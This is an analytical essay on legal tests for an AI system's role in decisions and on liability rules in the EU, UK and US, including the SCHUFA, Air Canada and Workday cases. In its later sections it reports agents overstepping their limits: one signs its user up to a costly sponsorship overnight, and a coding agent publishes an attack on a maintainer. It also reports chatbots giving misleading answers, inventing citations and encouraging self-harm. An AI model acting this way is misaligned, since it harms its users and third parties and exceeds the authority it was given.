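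The judgment doesn't set a threshold for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, notes that the CJEU took its account of the lenders' reliance on the score from the referring court, so another court could hear different evidence and reach a different result. The finding also covered only low scores. A bank may refuse many applicants with good scores, so the score worked more as a veto than as a full decision, though this distinction makes no practical difference to an applicant below the cut-off.

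Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances for the public employment service. Counsellors made the final decision on each jobseeker's support group, but the court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if it was decisive for the grouping. The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula was not enough. The ruling strengthens people's rights when a decision is automated, but it doesn't settle how much human involvement is needed for a decision not to count as automated.

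The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A clerk who approves whatever the system recommends would probably not meet that standard. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and the government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

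The British reform also lets organisations make significant automated decisions much more freely, as long as they tell the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, so a British scoring agency cannot be sure whether its scores count as automated decisions.

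### Three American thresholds

New York City has the oldest of the three American rules. Its Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion software that serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Employers who use such software must obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's consumer and worker protection department defined the phrase in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), a rule that took effect that July. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies when an employer does one of three things:

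- relies exclusively on the software's output;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

The middle condition produces odd results. The law doesn't cover an employer that weights the score and an interview at 50% each, because neither counts for more than the other, but it does cover an employer with ten criteria if the score counts for 11% and each of the others for slightly less than 10%.

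California's threshold is higher. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover significant decisions, which are those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the National Law Review.

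A business covered by the rules has to notify people beforehand, explain afterwards how it used the output, and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, and there are further exceptions for some hiring and work-allocation software. If a human takes part without meeting the three requirements, the business must describe what that human does. A bank whose clerk spends four seconds on each application would have to tell applicants what the clerk actually does, which is more than most laws require.

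The California Privacy Protection Agency originally wanted a lower threshold. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision because its output is a key factor. When the agency dropped this wording, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected that the opt-out now appeared to cover only decisions that fully replace a person's judgement. Others told the agency that companies would avoid the rules by adding minimal human involvement, and that employers in New York City had already done this.

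In its published responses, *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency said that a business cannot simply certify itself out of the rules, and that analysing an output includes spending the time and resources the analysis needs. It also refused a blanket exemption for decisions made with a calculator, because a calculator is covered if it replaces human judgement. This is consistent with a test of influence, which shouldn't depend on how sophisticated the software is.

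The agency's answer is a good reading of the text but a weaker prediction, because each business has to judge for itself whether its reviewers do enough. A business that wrongly decides they do sends no notice, so the people affected have no reason to complain.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a much lower threshold. It replaces the state's 2024 AI statute and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. It excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a human, unless the software produces an inference that influences the result.

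Suppose an employer's software ranks 300 applicants. The table shows how the rules would probably treat three ways of using the ranking.

| Rule | Recruiter reads every file and gives the rank minor weight | Trained recruiter reads every file but gives the rank most weight | Recruiter reads only the top 20 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered | Arguable since SCHUFA | Covered for the other 280 |
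| New York City | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| California | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for the other 280 |
| Colorado | Covered if the rank affects the outcome | Covered | Covered |

A careful human review takes the employer outside California's rules but not Colorado's. In Colorado, an applicant can ask for human review after a bad result, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The employer must also describe the technology's role in the decision within 30 days of making it.

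Colorado's act is the only one of the three that covers the division of liability in much detail. If a decision violates state anti-discrimination law, a court divides liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if its product materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. If an employer rejected applicants using a tool sold for scheduling shifts, it could not pass liability to a developer that had met its own disclosure duties. Generally, neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

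Under the act, using automated technology is also no defence to any legal obligation. California's AB 316 similarly bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The test of influence therefore determines who has extra duties and how companies share fault, but it never assigns fault to the software.

Enforcement is the weak part of Colorado's law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting. New York City's rule is reasonable, but the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit found significant gaps in its enforcement, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

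### Use first, role second

The EU's AI Act instead starts with a list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, and makes a system's role relevant only as a ground for exemption. The list includes software for evaluating job applicants and for assessing an individual's creditworthiness. All three recruiters in the table would therefore be using a high-risk system, unless an exemption applied. The provider must manage risks, document the system and show that it meets the requirements, while the deployer must inform people and assign competent human oversight.

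Article 6(3) exempts a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must have one of four limited roles:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as writing a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already set.
- It improves the result of something a human has already done, for example by polishing the wording of a finished evaluation.
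- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, however small its role. Credit scoring is a standard case of profiling, so a lender's scoring software stays high-risk even if the score barely affects the clerk's decision.

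In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The most important point for role classification, highlighted by the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2026), is that human involvement does not in itself change whether a system is high-risk. A provider cannot make its product low-risk by requiring a human to approve the output, because approval does not change what the product is for. How humans take part can still help show that a task is narrow or preparatory. Otherwise, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not take them out of the category.

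The AI Act's rule is better than one that rewards companies for adding a human, because a company has the duties even if it adds a nominal reviewer. Under California's test, a company can avoid the duties by showing that its reviewer does real work, so it has a strong incentive to overrate that work.

The draft's examples draw fine distinctions. The job-description software loses the exemption for narrow procedural tasks if it works out the necessary qualifications itself. Software that compiles performance records into a report for managers can qualify, as can software that extracts details from CVs. A system that assigns work by availability or location is outside the high-risk use altogether, but one that assigns delivery slots by workers' reliability scores is high-risk.

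The exemption for CV software is the most doubtful, because a narrow task can still cause harm. Suppose the program fails to recognise a foreign nursing qualification and leaves the field blank, and the recruiter then rejects the applicant for lacking the qualification. Although the program was designed for a clerical role, it determined the outcome, just as the wrongly matched credit record did in the loan example.

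According to Arthur Cox, under the draft guidelines the Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose or jointly influence a decision about someone. A company could otherwise build one agent to extract details from CVs, another to rank the applicants and a third to write the rejections, and claim an exemption for the first and third. The same principle covers connected agents that coordinate their actions. This is a sensible way to handle agents whose roles change from step to step, at least when one company puts the system together. When agents from different companies start working together during a task, it may be unclear who the provider of the combined system is.

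Classification still starts from the purpose the provider states for the system. But the European Commission would not accept a disclaimer at face value. If a company advertises a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, excluding recruitment in the terms of service will not keep the system out of the high-risk category. A deployer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs can itself become the provider and take on much heavier duties.

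The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The draft says that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It dates the same rules for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, to 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

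### Knowing and proving influence

Classifying a system by its influence on the decision is fairer to the person affected than classifying it by its label. The woman in the SCHUFA case could not have obtained a useful explanation from the lender, and she could not have obtained one from SCHUFA either if it had been classified as an "information supplier". The influence test also puts the duty to provide an explanation on the company that is able to give one.

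Companies need to know their role before anything goes wrong, but a customer can change that role by using the system differently. If a bank decided to refuse everybody below a certain score, the scoring agency might then be making automated decisions without having changed its code. The agency can protect itself to some extent by requiring lenders to disclose how they use its scores. Colorado's approach is fairer to developers because it ties their liability to uses they intended or sold the product for. The AI Act is more predictable still, but it achieves this by largely not measuring how much a system influences a decision.

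Proving that a score decides outcomes is harder than showing that it predicts them. Suppose a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores. This 98% refusal rate does not show how many refusals the score caused, because a low score often reflects missed payments that a clerk would also have noticed. If clerks who had not seen the scores would have refused 190 of the same applicants, the score changed about six outcomes. If they would have refused only 80, it changed about 116.

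The CJEU relied on a finding that low scores nearly always preceded refusals. That finding did not show that the banks would otherwise have lent the money. It is probably enough to justify giving applicants an explanation, but it would be weak evidence for making the agency pay compensation. For the same reason, a count of how often clerks override the software cannot alone settle whether it decides or advises.

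A bank could properly measure the score's influence by hiding the score in a random sample of applications and comparing the results. This would take time and perhaps lead to some bad loans, but a large lender could absorb that. An applicant could not run this test, and the companies hold all the useful evidence, including the logs, the cut-offs and the instructions to staff.

The obvious remedy is to make the company prove that its software did not matter. Colorado's attorney general could do something close to this, because the act allows rules on "materially influence" that include presumptions and objective indicators. A sensible rule would presume that a score influenced the decision if the clerk saw it before deciding, unless the deployer can show otherwise. Employers and banks would rightly object that this covers almost every tool they use. That breadth seems acceptable when the deployer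 owes only a notice or an explanation, which cost little, but before awarding compensation a court should want evidence that the outcome would have been different without the score.

The EU's consumer credit directive lets loan applicants have a person look at the file again without proving that the score was decisive.

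## The view that people and organisations answer whatever the AI's role

A company that cannot deny that its software influenced a decision may argue instead that the software acted by itself. People who think that humans and organisations should be held responsible, whatever the AI system's role, mainly want to rule out this excuse.

The case for this view is strong. Software has no money, so if a court blames the software, the victim bears the loss while the companies behind it keep what they earned. Those companies also chose what to test, which accounts the system could reach and when it had to stop and ask. Like the maker of IDx-DR, they can spread the cost of claims across their customers and insure against it, whereas a victim often learns of the risk only after being harmed.

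Role labels make the excuse more tempting because they are easy to change. If calling a system "autonomous" protected its owner, owners would soon describe many systems that way. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on this excuse, makes a similar point about legal immunity in general: a party that nobody can sue has less reason to take care, and injured people have to bear losses that were not their fault.

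### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and it bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no levels or role categories, so it treats a program that fetches records the same way as an agent that runs unattended.

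California's AB 316 still leaves defendants plenty to argue. While the bill was before the Senate, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, including evidence of what caused the harm or who else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and defendants could still rebut them. The California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316*, records that senators then amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained. The enacted text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. Defendants can also point to the fault of other people or companies, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*.

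Suppose a plumbing firm uses an AI agent to manage its bookings, and the agent cancels an emergency visit to a flat, which then floods. The firm cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided to cancel. It can argue that the flat had already flooded, that the agent's supplier had installed a faulty update, or that months of reliable service gave the firm no reason to expect a cancellation.

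Accepting the last of these arguments could bring the excuse back, because the more freely an agent plans, the more easily its owner can claim that nobody could have foreseen what it did. One answer is to judge foreseeability in general terms. Any firm can foresee that an agent will sometimes depart from its instructions, even if it cannot foresee the particular departure. This approach seems right, and without it AB 316 would have very little effect on cases involving the most autonomous systems.

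The committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, so the law mainly prevents future uses of that defence. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has similarly barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Air Canada's chatbot

The committee gave a Canadian example of a company trying this defence. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within days, but the airline refused the discount. It later admitted that the chatbot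 had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The BBC report that the California committee quoted attributes the "separate legal entity" claim to the airline, but the phrase is the tribunal's paraphrase. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

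The chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt decided to buy the tickets. This advisory role did not protect Air Canada. The airline said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

The decision gives weaker support to the view that a company is responsible whatever it does. Moffatt won by showing negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. The case is also a weak authority because an employee represented the airline and did not explain the legal basis for its main argument. Hedley (2024), in a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial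 analysis.

### Liability without carelessness in the EU

The EU's revised product liability directive goes further, because a claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Software now counts as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) notes that this includes AI systems and software that customers use online as a service. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

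If a defective program gives a patient too much insulin, the patient can claim from the company that made it, or from the importer if the maker is outside the EU. A hospital that only uses the program is not a manufacturer under the directive, but it becomes one if it substantially modifies the program outside the maker's control and then puts it into service.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about software that the claimant cannot inspect. Claimants can ask a court for access to the manufacturer's evidence. The court presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If proof is still excessively difficult, the court may accept that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage.

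But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would not cover Moffatt's overpaid fare or a wrongly refused loan or job application. Many of the automated decisions that most worry legislators cause this kind of loss.

A system's stated role also matters somewhat. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its presentation and labelling when deciding this. People may reasonably expect more safety from a diagnostic program sold for use without a doctor than from one sold to give specialists a second opinion. The label affects how safe the product has to be, but a product that falls short of that standard is still defective.

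### Workday and the return of role

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software from Workday, an American company. Every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

American federal discrimination law applies to employers, and it defines "employer" to include an employer's agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held, in an order on whether the case could proceed, that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform.

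She contrasted this with ordinary tools. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has not taken part in the decision, and neither has the email provider that delivers the rejections. According to Mobley, Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically. It rejected some candidates and recommended others, which is a large part of a recruiter's job.

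Lin refused to treat software differently from a human screener. To show what might happen otherwise, Lin described a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable as an agent, nobody would be.

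The order illustrates why the excuse must fail, but the AI's role still matters. An employer is answerable for discrimination whether it uses a spreadsheet or an AI screener. Whether the provider is also answerable depends on the part its software plays in the decision. Even if a court accepts that some person or company must answer, it still has to classify the software to decide which one.

That classification can be difficult. Some of Workday's features only make recommendations, which a recruiter then reviews. In the *Stanford Law Review* essay *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang argues that the provider is an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendations, but not if they treat them as one input among several. The same software could therefore make Workday one customer's agent and only a supplier to another, as with SCHUFA's scores.

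Agency law requires some control over the agent, so Chang also has to explain how an employer can control an agent whose scoring it cannot inspect. Chang argues that the *right* to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can audit the results, override them, switch features off or end the contract. The argument is plausible but awkward, because Workday can cite those same powers as evidence that the employer kept the decision. California's employment regulations of October 2025 avoid some of this difficulty because they define an agent by whether it performs a traditional employer's function, including through an automated system.

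### Where the Workday case stands

Lin's 2024 order decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and let him pursue the claim that the software disproportionately rejects people by race, age or disability. A law journal article, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), points out that the 1:50 a.m. rejection may have an innocent explanation. The software might have applied a minimum qualification that the employer set and Mobley did not meet.

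In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed in June 2026. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from California.

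On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of the people who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because it shows only that both groups of employers turned people down, not that they did so at the same rate. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

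### Classifying the step instead of the product

Because an agent's role can change during a task, *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that American courts classify the step that caused the harm. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which people's plans fit together, they adjust to each other, and each knows what the other intends. Yao does not think AI systems truly share plans with people, but users often rely on them as if they did. Harm can follow when the agent's actions no longer match the plan the user thinks they share.

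Yao distinguishes three types of interaction and divides joint planning into two forms:

| Interaction | Who plans | Legal comparison | Who is likely to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool | The human controls each step | An ordinary product | The maker, if a defect or missing warning caused the harm |
| Joint planning: AI follows instructions | The human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, for risky means that the user did not approve |
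| Joint planning: human follows advice | The AI recommends and the human carries it out | A professional who relies on a consultant | The human if they ignored clear warnings, the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for their own purposes | The developer, for a defective design |

To choose between them, a court would examine the agent's log, the timestamped record of instructions, messages, actions and approvals. Yao would have it ask four questions:

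- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk without asking first, such as an act that was irreversible, affected outsiders or had legal consequences?

If the harmful step served the user's goal, it is classified as joint planning even if the user never authorised it. If the step has no connection to that goal, or the agent adopted a new final aim, the agent has drifted. High risk creates a duty to ask for confirmation but doesn't determine the category.

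### The Davos sponsorship

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

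Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access, which plausibly included writing to strangers on his behalf and may even have included asking what a sponsorship would cost. The agent exceeded its authority when it committed him to pay.

The log should contain Heyneman's instruction, the agent's searches and messages, the negotiation, the payment terms, and any approvals or warnings. On the reported facts, the first two of Yao's questions have clear answers. Heyneman set the goal, and the agent pursued the sponsorship to reach it. The third depends on the permissions in the log, because permission to send messages does not necessarily include permission to agree to a price. The answer to the fourth is almost certainly yes, since the agent made a large financial commitment while its user was asleep.

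Yao therefore classifies the step as joint planning, not drift, and applies the control test from contractor law. Someone who hires a contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Heyneman specified a result and left the methods to the agent. If the system had no spending cap and could accept payment terms without asking, Yao would hold the developer, the tool provider or the deployer responsible. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts or make payments, he would share the blame.

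This result is fair, but the control test supports only part of it. The test gives a reason why Heyneman might not answer for the agent's methods. A human contractor would be liable for their own negligence, but an AI agent cannot be, so holding the developer liable needs another ground, such as defective design, which Yao also invokes. Contract law matters too, because the organisers wanted money under an agreement and could argue that they reasonably believed the agent was entitled to make it.

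Yao's other cases show why one label for a whole incident can be misleading. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had authorised it to fix bugs, respond to comments and write a blog. Yao treats the original delegation as joint planning and the attack as closer to drift, and asks why the agent could publish without human review. A court could reasonably disagree about the attack, since it might have been a misguided attempt to get the code accepted, which would connect it to the operator's goal.

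In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would hold the lawyers mainly responsible if the system had told them to check its citations, but the developer might share responsibility if the system had presented the invented decisions as real search results. The example of pure drift, which draws on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm without instruction from its vulnerable user. Yao would assign no fault to the user and hold the developer strictly liable.

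### Careful users and careful developers

If people had to answer for every harm their AI systems caused, however careful they had been, some would stop using systems that do more good than harm. A small charity might give up a translation agent that makes fewer mistakes than its volunteers, because a single claim for damages could ruin the charity.

The laws described here largely avoid this result. AB 316 removes one defence but does not make users liable without fault, so the charity could still show that it had acted reasonably. The EU directive is stricter, but it applies mainly to manufacturers. Yao's control test also protects users who did not choose or approve the harmful method. Under any of these rules, though, a careful user may still have to pay to defend a lawsuit.

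The objection is stronger for developers, who could be liable even after doing everything they reasonably could. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as employers' agents for decades and have not collapsed. This is only partly reassuring, because a biased recruiter affects one set of clients, whereas more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. One flaw could lead many of them to make claims at once, and that risk is harder to insure. Insurers could limit it by charging less for AI agents with spending caps and reliable logs, which would also reward more careful developers.

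### Dividing the bill

Holding people and organisations responsible whatever the AI's role does not determine how much each of them pays. Suppose an agent causes €100,000 of damage, and a court finds the developer 60% responsible, the deployer 30% and the user 10%. If each owes the victim the full amount, the victim can collect all of it from the deployer, which must then recover €60,000 from the developer and €10,000 from the user. The deployer may lose that €60,000 if the developer is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the victim bears the loss from the developer's bankruptcy instead.

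Under the EU directive, a company that has compensated the victim can claim against others liable for the same damage, but the details are left to national law. AB 316 sets no shares either. Companies can agree on their shares beforehand, and Chang sees these contracts as the normal way to divide the cost between a software provider and an employer. That works between two large companies, but a small customer may have to accept whatever terms the provider offers. The British approach of making a named company answerable for each self-driving vehicle at least makes it clear which company to turn to first.

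The AI's role is more useful for dividing responsibility than for deciding whether anyone is responsible. Each party's share can reasonably depend on who chose the goal, who chose the means and who could have stopped the harmful step. Yao's categories organise these facts well, but they do not produce percentages, and jurors may weigh the same facts quite differently.

### Missing logs

Yao's method depends on a record that the developer or deployer usually controls, and either may be the defendant. A company could keep poor logs or keep only the parts that help its defence. Yao would treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design. Courts could also assume that the missing material was unfavourable, or require the company that controlled the logging to disprove the claim.

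The Air Canada and Workday rulings both put the burden on the party best able to produce the evidence. Air Canada disputed Moffatt's figures but produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way. In July 2025, Lin ruled that Workday could leave a customer out of the age group only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had not used the AI features to score or screen candidates.

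These remedies work less well when nobody recorded the necessary fact. Workday says the data its opponents obtained does not include applicants' ages, which makes it hard to show that the software disadvantaged older people. A court can fairly assume the worst about a missing record only if the company should have kept it. Legislators would therefore need to specify what an agent's log must contain. Yao suggests prompts, actions, approvals and permissions, recorded in a form that reveals tampering.

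Even a complete log is no use to a victim if the responsible person has no money, which may happen when an individual runs an agent from home. Yao accepts that compulsory insurance or a no-fault compensation fund would help such victims more.

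## Whether two people would give the same system the same role

Even with a complete log of what happened, someone has to decide what role the software had. If two competent people read the same log and assign different roles, responsibility depends on who read it. The classification also has to stay correct while the system is in use. One that was correct when a hospital bought its software is little help if the software's role had changed by the time a patient was harmed.

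*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) treats a taxonomy as a failure if different people cannot apply it reliably. The simplest test is to have at least two people classify the same items separately and then compare their answers. Researchers generally aim for at least 90% agreement, although 70% may be enough for an exploratory study.

### One radiology workflow under six schemes

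Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks waiting chest scans by urgency and drafts a report on each one. A radiologist opens the scans in that order, edits the drafts where necessary and signs them. The table shows how six of the schemes would probably classify the ranking and the drafting.

| Scheme | Ranking the scans | Drafting the reports | What the scheme measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT taxonomy | Augmentative | Autonomous, Level I | Clinical work |
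| IMDRF grid, for a life-threatening condition | Category III | Category III or IV | Output and severity |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Arguable | Not covered if the radiologist properly reviews the draft | Legal or similar effect, and human involvement |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | No exemption | No exemption | Intended use |
| Five user roles | Observer, or collaborator if the radiologist can reorder the list | Collaborator or approver | User involvement |
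| Epoch AI's ratings | 5 | 3 or 4 | Share of labour |

In CPT, the American Medical Association classifies software by the clinical work it does, so a draft containing findings and a conclusion counts as an interpretation of the scan even if a radiologist checks every report. At Level I, a doctor still decides what to do with that interpretation. The ranking is harder to place, because "urgent" is a classification and perhaps also a conclusion.

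On the IMDRF grid, the category depends on the severity of the condition as well as on how the output is used. A collapsed lung can kill within hours, so software that helps to diagnose one is in category III. It would be in category IV if the draft counted as the diagnosis, which is a reasonable reading if the emergency team acts on drafts before anyone signs them. A draft used in the same way for a minor, stable abnormality would belong in a lower category.

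Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the output affects the patient and what people do with it. A radiologist who reads the scan and can change the report has made the decision. But nobody separately decides the order of the queue, and a long wait could affect a patient as seriously as a refused loan. After the SCHUFA judgment, a patient could therefore argue that the ranking is itself an automated decision.

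Adding or removing the radiologist's signature does not change the AI Act result. The exemption in Article 6(3) is available only for the uses listed in Annex III, and medical software that needs an outside safety assessment is high-risk by a separate route.

The last two schemes describe how work is divided, and neither was written for hospitals. Under Feng's user roles, a radiologist who can rewrite any part of a draft is a collaborator (Level 2), and one who can only accept or reject it is an approver (Level 4). Epoch AI's ratings depend on how much of the job the software completes. If the radiologist rewrites half of each draft, the rating is probably 3, and if they correct only an occasional sentence, it is 4.

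Most differences between schemes are harmless, because a draft can be autonomous for billing without being an automated decision in data protection law. They cause trouble when someone applies a term from one scheme in another. A hospital's lawyer might argue that the supplier must pay because the billing code describes the software as autonomous, and the supplier's lawyer might reply that a doctor made the decision under Article 22, but neither classification establishes who was careless.

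Different answers within one scheme are a bigger problem. Some come from missing facts, such as whether the radiologist can reorder the list. Others depend on whether the person classifying the system looks at the whole workflow or at each function. The workflow as a whole seems to leave the decision with the radiologist, who signs everything. But if the software ranks a collapsed lung fortieth and the radiologist reaches it three hours later, even a perfect report comes too late. Classifying the ranking and the drafting separately is surely better, even though it adds paperwork.

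### How closely raters agree

Cihon, Stein and colleagues tested agreement directly in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, their pilot of scoring agents by reading code. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen on five attributes, each with three levels:

- what actions the agents can take;
- how far the developer has closed off their working environment;
- whether their interactions follow a fixed or bounded course;
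- how often they consult a human;
- how well people can see what they are doing.

The researchers looked for particular settings in the code, such as one that determines whether an agent consults a human after every step, consults one only about when to stop, or never waits for one.

They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

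Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. By attribute, it was 0.67 for the course of interactions, 0.65 for consulting a human, 0.60 for the environment, 0.47 for visibility and 0.30 for actions.

The kappa of 0.30 for actions is worrying because what an agent can do largely determines how much harm it can cause. It is low partly because most applications received the same score, which makes chance agreement high. In the final scores, eight applications were at the highest level for actions and two at the middle level. If the researchers' individual scores were split in the same way, any two researchers would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they actually agreed about 78% of the time. The same estimate for consulting a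 human is about 84%. Both figures are good enough for an exploratory study but fall short of 90%.

Some difficulty remains because developers add their own tools to AutoGen, so its settings don't reveal everything an agent can do. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and they don't think the current categories can settle this.

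They describe two of their applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one sub-agent that involves a human and others that work without one. Their scoring rules put mixed arrangements at the middle level, but their final scores for human involvement put Dream Team at the highest level of autonomy and GraphRAG at the lowest. There may be a good reason in the code, but a developer who read only the rules could not have predicted either score.

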